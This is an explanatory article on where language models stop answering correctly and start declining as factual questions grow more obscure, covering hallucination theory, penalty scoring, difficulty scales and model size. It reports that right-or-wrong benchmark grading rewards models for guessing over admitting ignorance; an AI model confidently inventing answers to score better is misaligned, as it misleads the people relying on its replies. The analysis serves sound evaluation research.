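# Where Language Models Stop Answering and Start Saying "I Don't Know" as Questions Get Harder

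## Two curves: when a model is right and when it declines

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers first fit it to an enormous body of text (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation (post-training). The model learns many facts in the process. It will almost certainly be right about where Einstein was born, but if asked about a minor nineteenth-century botanist, it may give a wrong answer or reply "I don't know". As questions get harder, the model's accuracy falls and it may decline to answer more often. These changes need not begin at the same level of difficulty. If accuracy falls well before the model starts declining to answer, it will give many false answers to the questions in between.

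Researchers mostly study this through closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer without a search engine or an article to read. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the name. Most earlier work had given the model a text containing the answer or let it look one up. The 2020 experiments gave models with up to about 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) only the question, so a right answer had to come from the parameters or from luck.

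### How a model answers without the fact

Next-word prediction lets a model write a sentence about a fact it hasn't learned. A model trained on thousands of birthdays has learned that a birthday question calls for a day and a month, and it can supply them for anybody. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

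Spelling doesn't go wrong like this, because it has patterns a model can learn. The companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares birthdays to a photo-labelling task. With enough labelled photos, a program learns to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, no program would do well on new photos, however advanced.

Kalai and colleagues formalize this by relating generation to a simpler task, sorting valid statements from errors. Half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can sort them by accepting those it assigns more than a certain probability and rejecting the rest. They prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its sorting error rate, less some small corrections. For patternless facts that never appeared in training, sorting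 is no better than chance, so the model must generate errors.

How many such facts are there? The paper borrows an old statistical estimate due to Alan Turing: the share of observations that have turned up exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In full, with N training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the bound is

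error rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the true frequencies at one particular cut-off. With 100 million examples the N term is about 1.5 percentage points. The authors argue that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

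The bound covers only arbitrary facts and models straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system consisting of a question-and-answer database, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Rare facts guarantee that a model will lack some answers, but it can decline those questions instead of making something up.

### Counting the refusals and the errors

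Abstention is a response that declines to give an answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, treats it as a spectrum from hedged or self-contradictory replies to a flat "I don't know". The survey lists several reasons for abstaining: the question may have no answer, answering may do harm, or the model's confidence may fall below some threshold. Only the last reason concerns difficulty. A hallucination is a wrong or invented answer given as if it were true. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers instead of declining.

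Those definitions don't specify what to divide by, and the choice matters a good deal. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The top three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the bottom two are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
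| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 33% | 99% |

The bottom row is the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, a widely followed benchmark of 6,000 questions on law, health, software and other professional fields. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, so it estimates how often a model answers when it doesn't know the answer. A model can therefore be very accurate and still score badly on it. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy at 79% and the highest net score (right minus wrong) at 67. Those scores imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

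### When answering pays

Whether a model should answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth p − L(1 − p) points on average, and declining is worth 0. Answering pays when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 means answering only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 means 75%, and a penalty of 9 means 90%. In general, a threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input.

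Papers write the rule with different scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1 − t gives the version in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), where a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns nothing. Adding t to each of those gives the version Moon tested, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns t. The break-even probability is t in every version.

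In an ordinary accuracy test, L is zero. The threshold is then also zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 tries, while declining never earns credit. Kalai and colleagues state formally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. They found that nine of ten influential benchmarks grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a 1-to-10 rubric, under which "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboard tests keep rewarding guesses. They want the mainstream tests to penalise errors and state the threshold in the instructions.

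On SimpleQA, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 to 22 when wrong answers carry no penalty, but any penalty above about 0.04 of a point reverses the order. At a penalty of 1, the scores per 100 questions are −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and at a penalty of 3 they are −201 and −56. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, so by the 75% standard even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious of the two, answered far too often.

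Awkwardly, penalty scoring can rank a program that refuses every question above most models, because refusing scores zero. AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, and when it came out in November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so such a program would have come fourth. Scores also depend on what the model has been told. AA-Omniscience instructs it to answer only if confident, without naming a number. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that retrieve documents before answering, sets the penalty at 4, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. It gives the products no such instruction, because it aims to measure how they behave as shipped. A poor score in that setting may reflect a different view of how much errors matter rather than bad judgement about what the system knows.

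The argument of Kalai and colleagues seems hard to fault as an account of incentives, but it is weaker as an account of what any particular model does. The theorem identifies the best response to a grading scheme, and a model's actual behavior may be far from the best response to any scheme. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cautions that a scoring rule provides an incentive but not the knowledge of p needed to act on it, and Moon found that small open models hardly reacted when the stated threshold rose. The incentives themselves have shifted a little since 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a prominent composite index whose October 2026 edition gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination on the same test.

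### Drawing the curves

An overall score does not show where a model goes wrong along the range from famous to obscure subjects. To find out, a researcher can order questions by difficulty and ask the model each one twice, once forbidding abstention and once allowing it. Moon's study includes both conditions. When forced to answer, its 12 main models got 35% to 61% of the questions right.

The accuracy curve uses the forced answers and shows the share of questions the model gets right at each difficulty when it must answer. The abstention curve uses the free answers and shows the share it declines when it is allowed to. Coverage is the share it answers, or 100% minus the abstention rate. A curve's midpoint is the difficulty at which it crosses 50%. Its transition width is the range of difficulty over which it moves between 10% and 90%, so a smaller width means a sharper boundary.

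Most curves of this kind are roughly S-shaped, and researchers usually fit them with the logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0. If z = k(x − m), the midpoint is m and the width, measured between the points where the curve equals 0.1 and 0.9, is 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.4/k.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of how often a fact occurs in the training text, so that x = 2 means 100 mentions and x = 3 means 1,000. Harder questions are to the left. Say the model's accuracy is logistic(2(x − 3)) and its chance of answering is logistic(2(x − 2)). Both curves have a width of about 2.2, or a factor of nearly 160 in mentions. Their midpoints are one unit apart, since the model needs 1,000 mentions to be right half the time but only 100 to answer half the time. Assume for now that, among questions with the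 same x, whether the model answers is independent of whether it would be right.

| Mentions | x | Accuracy if forced | Answers | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 12% | under 1% | 12% | 88% |
| 100 | 2 | 12% | 50% | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| 316 | 2.5 | 27% | 73% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 50% | 88% | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 88% | 98% | 86% | 12% | 2% |

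At x = 2.5, the model would be right 27% of the time if it answered every question, but it answers only 73% of them, so about 53% of all questions (0.73 × 0.73) get a wrong answer. This is the highest rate of wrong answers on the scale, and it occurs exactly halfway between the two curves' midpoints. The rate is much lower for the most obscure facts. At 10 mentions, the model would almost never be right, but it declines most questions, and only 12% get a wrong answer.

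The 53% figure depends partly on the assumption of independence. At x = 2.5 the model answers 73% of questions and can be right on only 27%, so even if it answers every question it would get right, 46% get a wrong answer. If it instead declines exactly the questions it would have got right, 73% get a wrong answer. The gap between the curves therefore sets a minimum error rate, however well the model chooses which questions to answer. Removing that minimum requires moving the answering curve. If the curve shifts one unit to the right, onto the accuracy curve, and independence still holds, the worst point is x = 3, where 25% of questions get a wrong answer.

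### Why matching curves are not self-knowledge

Even if the two curves coincide, the model may not be declining the questions it would get wrong. For example, a model that would get 50 of 100 questions right at x = 3 if forced to answer might decline 50 of them. If it declines 50 at random, it will get about 25 of the rest right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers is still about 50%. If it declines the 50 it would have got wrong, that accuracy is 100%. The curves are the same in both cases because they show only accuracy when forced to answer and the share of questions declined.

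A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) describes a model that has the first property without the second. It is right on 30% of questions and attaches 30% confidence to every answer, so it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

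The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the probability of winning that bet, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can rank its answers well and still be badly calibrated.

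AUROC can also mislead when questions vary in difficulty. If the invented model's confidence depends only on how often a fact was mentioned, its AUROC is about 0.91 over questions spread evenly from x = 1 to x = 5, but exactly 0.5 among questions with the same number of mentions. Such confidence is useful for separating famous facts from obscure ones, but it doesn't show which of several equally obscure facts the model has learned. One remedy is to sort questions into ten equal-sized bands of difficulty, compute AUROC within each band and average the results, as *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* does when comparing models' confidence in English and in African languages.

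Even a well-calibrated model must decline many questions it would have answered correctly to reduce its errors if its confidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model with well-calibrated confidence, a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, which it describes as consistent with the average in published work. Cutting the error rate to 5% by declining the least confident answers also discards 52% of the correct ones. This loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95. If the published values come from questions of mixed difficulty, the AUROC among equally obscure facts may well be lower than 0.71.

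For any real model, we need to find out three things: whether the boundary between answering and declining is sharp or gradual, whether it is in the right place given where accuracy falls and how heavily wrong answers are penalised, and whether it moves with model size. A gradual boundary can be appropriate, because a model that could identify exactly which facts it held would have an answering curve identical to its accuracy curve, including the slope. A model that could go only by a subject's fame would do best to switch abruptly from answering to declining, at about 3,500 mentions in the invented example with a penalty of 3. Larger models hold more facts, but OpenAI suggests that a small model may find it easier to identify what it can't answer. A model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little has to work out whether it has enough to answer. LFM3-1.7B,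 which going by its name has 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current AA-Omniscience board, at 8%.

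## Building a scale of difficulty

For the invented model in the last section, the horizontal axis showed the exact number of times each fact occurred in the training text. Researchers can't get this count for almost any real model, because most developers keep the training text secret. They have to use another measure of difficulty, and their choice affects both where the boundary appears to lie and how sharp it looks.

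### Page views and other measures of fame

Studies usually use entity popularity as a stand-in for difficulty, meaning how well known the person, place or thing in the question is. Most measure it by Wikipedia page views. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used this measure for PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. The team drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, covering 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a place's country. They turned each fact into a question with a template and recorded the subject's monthly page views. Page views are easy to collect and don't require access to the training text, which OpenAI had not released for GPT-3.

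Researchers then usually take logarithms and cut the list into bands. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used deciles, with 30 Polish names in each of the ten bands for every subject area. Deciles hold equal numbers of names but can cover unequal ranges of fame, so the top band may run from locally famous to world famous.

Different measures of fame can give very different results for the same subject. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) gives the examples of ESPN and Dell Technologies, which each have at least 15 links in the study's graph of facts but appear only once in a 100-million-token sample of Wikipedia. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) Missing pages can also distort a measure. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) sets the popularity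 of anything without a Wikipedia page to zero, so a much-discussed subject without a page gets the same score as one nobody has heard of.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) checked how well page views track what a model has read. They could do this because the OLMo models' training text is public. They counted views only through the end of 2024, when that text ends, since later fame can't have affected the models' training. Across 2,000 entities, page views and mentions in the training text had an average rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

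That correlation is less reassuring than it looks, because the sample included only the 200 least-mentioned and the 200 most-mentioned entities of each type. A measure that separated these two groups but ordered each one randomly would score 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.41 for the common entities and 0.10 for the rare ones. Correlations shrink over a narrow range, but 0.10 is close to zero. Page views seem good enough for separating famous entities from obscure ones, but they barely rank the obscure ones against each other, which is where a model ought to be declining to answer.

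### Counting in the training text

For the few models with an open training text, researchers can count directly how often a phrase appears in it. The standard tool is infini-gram, which keeps an index of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. All copies of a phrase sit next to each other in the index, so finding the first and last gives the count. One public index covers Dolma v1.7, which has 2.6 trillion tokens in 3.4 billion documents. A query takes about thirty milliseconds, according to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026). Building an index takes much longer. Mozafari and colleagues needed a week on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each to index 7.4 trillion tokens.

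Exact matching can undercount or overcount. It misses copies that differ only by a curly quotation mark or a line break, so *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* treats its counts of copied sentences as a minimum. The OLMo 2 models also finish pretraining on a separate mix that the index doesn't cover. Short names can be overcounted because they match other words. In lower case, "US" is usually a pronoun, and Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove such ambiguous aliases before counting. The text being searched also has to match the model's training data, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) cautions that Dolma v1.7 only approximates what OLMo 2 was trained on.

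A bigger problem is that a name can be common while the fact asked about is rare. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) therefore counted documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Software first had to identify which entity each name referred to, which took about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text. Kandpal and colleagues then read a sample of 300 matched documents and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

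So about 40% of the matches were useless, but the pair count is still much better than counting either name alone. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the single-name counts did not correlate with accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every matched document for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Its accuracy dropped most on the questions that had lost the most documents, so the counts measure something that matters to learning. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so rare facts weren't simply harder questions.

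Rank correlations between document counts in five collections, including Wikipedia and several large web scrapes, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so counts from one collection predict the relative order of counts in another fairly well. This gives some support to using counts from a public collection as a guide to a model whose training data is undisclosed.

Studies differ in how they count mentions of a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) requires both names in the same sentence and assumes that the sentence states the fact. Infini-gram can look for two phrases up to 1,000 tokens apart, but *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that it returns only an estimate once either phrase has more than 500,000 hits. Kandpal and colleagues excluded zero counts as probable linking errors, and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) also excluded them, partly because zero has no logarithm.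 Their scales therefore start at one mention and leave out facts the model never saw.

### Topics, invented names and steps

Questions about invented names supply the missing end of the scale. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombined parts of real terms and kept the results with no match in Dolma v1.7. A later web search flagged 4.6% of those checked as existing. A question about something that doesn't exist has no right answer, so these questions can measure how often a model declines to answer but not how often it would be right.

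A coarser scale rates difficulty by topic. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) counted the publications on each of 24 research topics in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. When a topic has more papers, each fact appears more often, but there are also more facts to learn, and the publication count can't separate these two effects.

Researchers often measure the difficulty of a reasoning problem by the number of steps between question and answer, which the problem's writer can set exactly. But counting steps means treating them all as equally hard and assuming that the model takes the intended route. A question that requires two facts about obscure people may well be harder than one that requires five facts about famous people.

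### Scales made from models' own answers

These scales are all guesses about what a model will find hard. A more direct method is to ask the model each question many times and use its pass rate, the share of attempts it gets right. The pass rate reflects everything that makes a question hard for that model, including causes nobody has thought to measure.

Using a model's pass rate to judge the same model is circular, though. If a model has exactly a 50% chance on every question in a set and attempts each one ten times, by luck alone it will answer about 17% of the questions correctly three times or fewer, and another 17% seven times or more. If a researcher sorts the questions by these results and plots accuracy from the same attempts, accuracy will climb from under 30% to over 70%, even though the questions are all equally hard. With a single attempt per question, accuracy will jump from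 0% to 100%, so any model would appear to have a perfectly sharp boundary.

Fresh attempts remove the effect of luck, and in this example they would give a flat line at 50%. Even then, accuracy plotted against the model's own pass rate has to follow the diagonal because the two are the same quantity, so we can't learn anything about the model from the curve's midpoint and width. The pass rate is still a sensible axis for the abstention curve, where we want to know whether the model declines the questions it tends to get wrong. For the accuracy curve, the pass rates should come from other models.

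*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) sorts questions into seven tiers of obscurity according to which of six "landmark" models answer them correctly. The sixth tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and the next landmark down did not, so Li calls Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on that tier inflated by construction and leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the main comparison. The method also drops the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker landmark answered correctly and a stronger one did not. Some of those are probably ambiguous, as Li argues, but dropping them makes the tiers look more orderly than the original questions were.

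### Where fame predicts errors poorly

In PopQA, the correlation between the logarithm of an entity's page views and answering correctly was only about 0.1 for the weakest model and 0.4 for the strongest. Guessing partly explains these low correlations. Accuracy on questions about an entity's country was high and showed no trend with fame, probably because models can often guess the country from the name.

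In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which was meant. The models had to choose, so every wrong choice counted as a hallucination. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the 2,925 questions. Models did better on these questions than on the rest in all eight settings tested, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply favoured famous names. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking, the figures were 17.4% and 34.2%.

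Hu and colleagues conclude that a raw preference for famous names can't explain the errors. One of their examples suggests why. The description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten, except that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. To rule out Einstein, a model needs to recall that he won it, which is a very well-known fact. Models made more errors when they lacked the fact about the wrong scientist than when they lacked the one about the right scientist. Fame may therefore help here as it does elsewhere, by making facts easier to recall. A difficulty scale for these questions would then need to measure the fame of the wrong candidate rather than that of the right answer.

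In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found that frequency had almost no effect on hallucination. Their models had to match phrases in hospital discharge summaries to numbered concepts in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and a hallucination was a code that doesn't exist. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its hallucination rate was −0.04, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself had no detectable effect.

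I would not read this as evidence that exposure is irrelevant.

 

Born and colleagues counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries rather than in training text. Doctors' notes contain the names of conditions, not their code numbers, so a condition that is common in the notes may have a code that hardly ever appears online. The measure also leaves out most of the mistakes. When told which phrases to code, Claude Opus 4.6 got 45% of its codes right and invented 14%, and the remaining 41% or so were real codes for the wrong concept. Those errors could depend heavily on frequency without affecting the correlation.

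### How a noisy scale hides a sharp boundary

Even a scale that is right on average can make a boundary look much more gradual than it is. Suppose a model's accuracy is really logistic(6(x − m)), where x is the base-10 logarithm of exposure, so one unit is a decade (a factor of ten). The transition is then about 0.7 decades wide.

The researcher can't see x, only a score such as page views. Among questions with the same score, let true exposure be spread normally around it, with a standard deviation of s decades. Some of these questions lie well above the boundary and others well below it, and the measured accuracy is an average over them all. For a true slope k, the averaged curve is close to a logistic function with slope

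k/√(1 + πk²s²/8).

With k = 6 and s = 1, the square root is about 3.9. The apparent slope falls to about 1.5, and the width grows to about 2.8 decades. (The formula is an approximation; exact averaging gives 2.7.)

| Scatter in the scale (s, in decades) | Apparent width, true slope 6 | Apparent width, true slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

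Noise widens a sharp curve far more than a gradual one, so it hides differences between models. At s = 1, true slopes of 6 and 2 become apparent slopes of 1.5 and 1.2. Even if accuracy jumped straight from 0% to 100%, the curve would appear about 2.6 decades wide.

A researcher who knew s could in principle correct for the blurring, but when the scale is this noisy, a small error in the measured slope becomes a large error in the corrected one. With s = 1, an apparent slope of 1.54 implies a true slope of 6, while 1.50 implies 4.4. It's safer to treat a measured width as an upper limit on the true width, as long as the scale wasn't built from the model's own answers.

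Averaging over different kinds of questions has the same effect, even on a perfect scale. If each kind has its own midpoint, and the midpoints are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the same formula applies. With only two kinds, the combined curve has a different shape. For example, if two equal groups have slopes of 6 and midpoints two decades apart, each group's curve has a width of 0.7, but the combined curve has a width of about 2.5. The combined curve is flat at 50% in the middle, where the model gets nearly all of one group right and nearly all of the other wrong.

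Real question sets mix many kinds of questions. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call low frequency a "necessary but insufficient condition" for long-tail knowledge, and sort the other factors by language, culture, specialist field and date. This mixing also affects abstention curves. In Brzezinka's study, Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time on cities, so a pooled curve would describe neither. Fitting a separate curve to each kind of question helps, but it requires many more questions.

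### How many questions each point needs

If a model gets half of n questions right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(0.25/n) on either side of 50%. With 30 questions in a difficulty band, that is 18 percentage points, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 32% to 68%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 questions per band, or 3,850 for ten bands. PopQA is big enough, with about 1,400 questions per decile. Kandpal and colleagues left out any band with fewer than 500 questions.

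Repeating the same questions is no substitute for asking more questions. Brzezinka tested accuracy on 24 real names per decile, with five answers for each name. The resulting 120 answers per decile give a precise estimate of the model's accuracy on those 24 names, but they are much weaker evidence about its accuracy on other names of similar fame.

The simple formula fails near the ends of the curve, which matters because the transition width is measured between 10% and 90%. If a model declines none of 30 questions, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which PopQA uses, runs from 0% to about 11%, so 30 questions aren't enough to tell whether the curve has reached 10%. Fitting one logistic function to all the questions at once makes better use of small samples, but only if the true curve has roughly that shape.

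### Scoring the refusals

Some models decline questions even when told to answer, so the researcher has to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model gets 20% of the questions in one difficulty band right and 50% wrong, and declines the other 30%. Its accuracy is 20% if refusals count as wrong, 50% if they count as right, and 29% if they are left out. Since refusals tend to be more common on harder questions, the choice changes the shape of the accuracy curve as well as its height.

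Counting refusals as correct can completely flatten the accuracy curve. Brzezinka used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether answers were factually correct, and it marked about 88% of explicit refusals as correct. As a result, Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four models compared that declined any questions, appeared equally accurate on famous and obscure names. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose from 0% in the bottom decile to 25% in the top decile. A second judge, GPT-5.2, marked refusals as correct far less often, so the apparent shape of the curve depended partly on which model judged the answers.

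Counting refusals as wrong answers understates what a cautious model knows. Li scores refusals this way, and the scores of successive Claude Opus releases fall from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop mostly to more frequent refusals and treats such scores as lower bounds on what the models know. Excluding refusals overstates what a model knows if it can to some extent recognize which questions it would get wrong, because it is more likely to be right on the questions that remain.

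The cleanest solution is to report right, wrong and declined separately, and to draw the accuracy curve only from runs in which the model answered every question. When a model declines some questions, the separate figures still put limits on its accuracy under forced answering. In the example above, that accuracy must lie between 20%, if the model would have got every declined question wrong, and 50%, if it would have got them all right.

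## How accuracy falls as facts become rarer, and how model size moves the curve

At the end of 2022, two teams measured accuracy in families of models of different sizes. Kandpal and colleagues plotted it against the number of training documents that name both the subject and the answer, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* plotted it against the subject's page views. In both studies, accuracy rose with exposure and larger models did better overall, but the results differed somewhat on whether size helps with the rarest facts.

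### The first curves

Kandpal and colleagues mainly tested two model families with public training text, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). Each prompt contained four worked examples followed by a trivia question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. The largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents in the training text to above 55% on those with about 10,000.

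Accuracy therefore rose by about 30 percentage points over a thousandfold increase in exposure. On a logistic curve, this corresponds to a slope of about 0.43 per decade and a transition width of about ten decades, compared with 2.2 decades for the invented model in the first section. Measured accuracy stays well below 90% throughout.

The curve is this gradual partly because of the method. Exact matching marks some correct answers wrong, which lowers the top of the curve, and mixing different questions blurs it. But by the blurring formula in the last section, a perfectly sharp boundary would look this gradual only if the midpoints of individual questions had a standard deviation of about 3.7 decades, a factor of nearly 5,000. Miscounting alone seems unlikely to cause so much scatter, so either questions differ enormously in how much exposure they need, or a model's recall of a single fact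 also improves gradually with exposure.

On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. On questions with fewer than 100, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and concluded that good accuracy on rare facts might require about a quadrillion parameters. That estimate looks too pessimistic if the true relation is S-shaped, because a line fitted to the shallow bottom of the curve misses the steeper part above it.

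*When Not to Trust Language Models* found less benefit from model size for rare facts. On its PopQA questions, GPT-3 scored 35% overall and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scored 25%, but nearly all the gain from size came from questions about subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, accuracy was 15% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, 16% for the 20-billion-parameter one and 19% for the strongest GPT-3. The paper concludes that larger models can reliably recall facts about less popular subjects, but that no practical size will cover much of the long tail.

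Guessing could account for much of that flatness. Suppose a model can correctly guess the answers to 14% of these questions without knowing the facts. The 6-billion-parameter model would then know only about 1.2% of the rest. If the larger model had double the odds of knowing each fact, it would know about 2.3% of the rest, and its accuracy would be only 16%. The 14% is an assumption, but PopQA contains many guessable questions, such as which country a place is in.

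The same paper used its curve to limit Wikipedia searches to subjects below a popularity threshold. This raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Searching for every subject did worse because misleading passages sometimes led the model to give wrong answers about popular subjects that it would have answered correctly without searching.

### Removing the documents

Rare facts might be hard for some reason other than rarity, so Kandpal and colleagues ran the retraining experiment described in the last section. They drew 100 trivia questions from each tenfold band of document counts and deleted the matching documents, which made up about 30% of C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text.

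The retrained model did much worse on well-covered questions, but it had also trained for 30% fewer steps than the original, which made it slightly weaker overall. The team tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the general weakness affects those questions too. They could have corrected for it by comparing the drop on those questions with the drop on questions whose documents they had kept. Still, a slight overall loss probably can't explain such a large drop.

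The experiment gives good evidence that exposure causes recall, but it doesn't show the shape of the curve, because every targeted fact went from its original count to roughly zero. To measure the shape, a researcher would have to plant facts in controlled numbers of documents, say 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and train models of several sizes on the same text.

### One formula for size and exposure

Smith and colleagues (2026) combined model size and exposure in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. A verification program looked for each reference in scholarly databases and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Matching details raised the score and contradictory ones lowered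 it. The team multiplied the result by a rating of relevance to the topic to get a quality score from 0 to 1.

Human reviewers agreed with the program on 94.4% of 301 ratings. In every disagreement, the program had failed to confirm a real paper, so it never marked a fake paper as real. One author co-founded the company that makes the program, and the other four carried out this check.

For 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

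quality = logistic(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters and S the number of works on the topic. The paper doesn't give a unit for P, but it has to be billions. With the raw count, the formula would give even a one-billion-parameter model over 99.9% on the rarest topic. The model of that size actually averaged 8%.

The formula gives these values for three sizes of model:

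| Topic (works in OpenAlex) | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 4% | 15% | 35% |
| Microfinance loan repayment (1,341) | 8% | 26% | 53% |
| Girls education (71,707) | 17% | 44% | 71% |
| Energy (8,631,334) | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Setting quality to one half gives the midpoint, log₁₀ S = (5.19 − 1.48 log₁₀ P)/0.46, where S is the number of works on a topic and P is the model's parameter count in billions. The midpoint falls from about 220,000 works at 70 billion parameters to about 800 at 405 billion. A less than sixfold increase in model size therefore lowers the midpoint by a factor of about 280, or roughly a factor of ten per doubling.

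The curve is so shallow that a modest rise in quality corresponds to a very large sideways shift. At a fixed model size, going from 10% to 90% quality takes about 9.6 decades of S (4.4/0.46), while the topics span only 5.4 decades. On any one topic in the table, going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters adds about 19 to 27 points.

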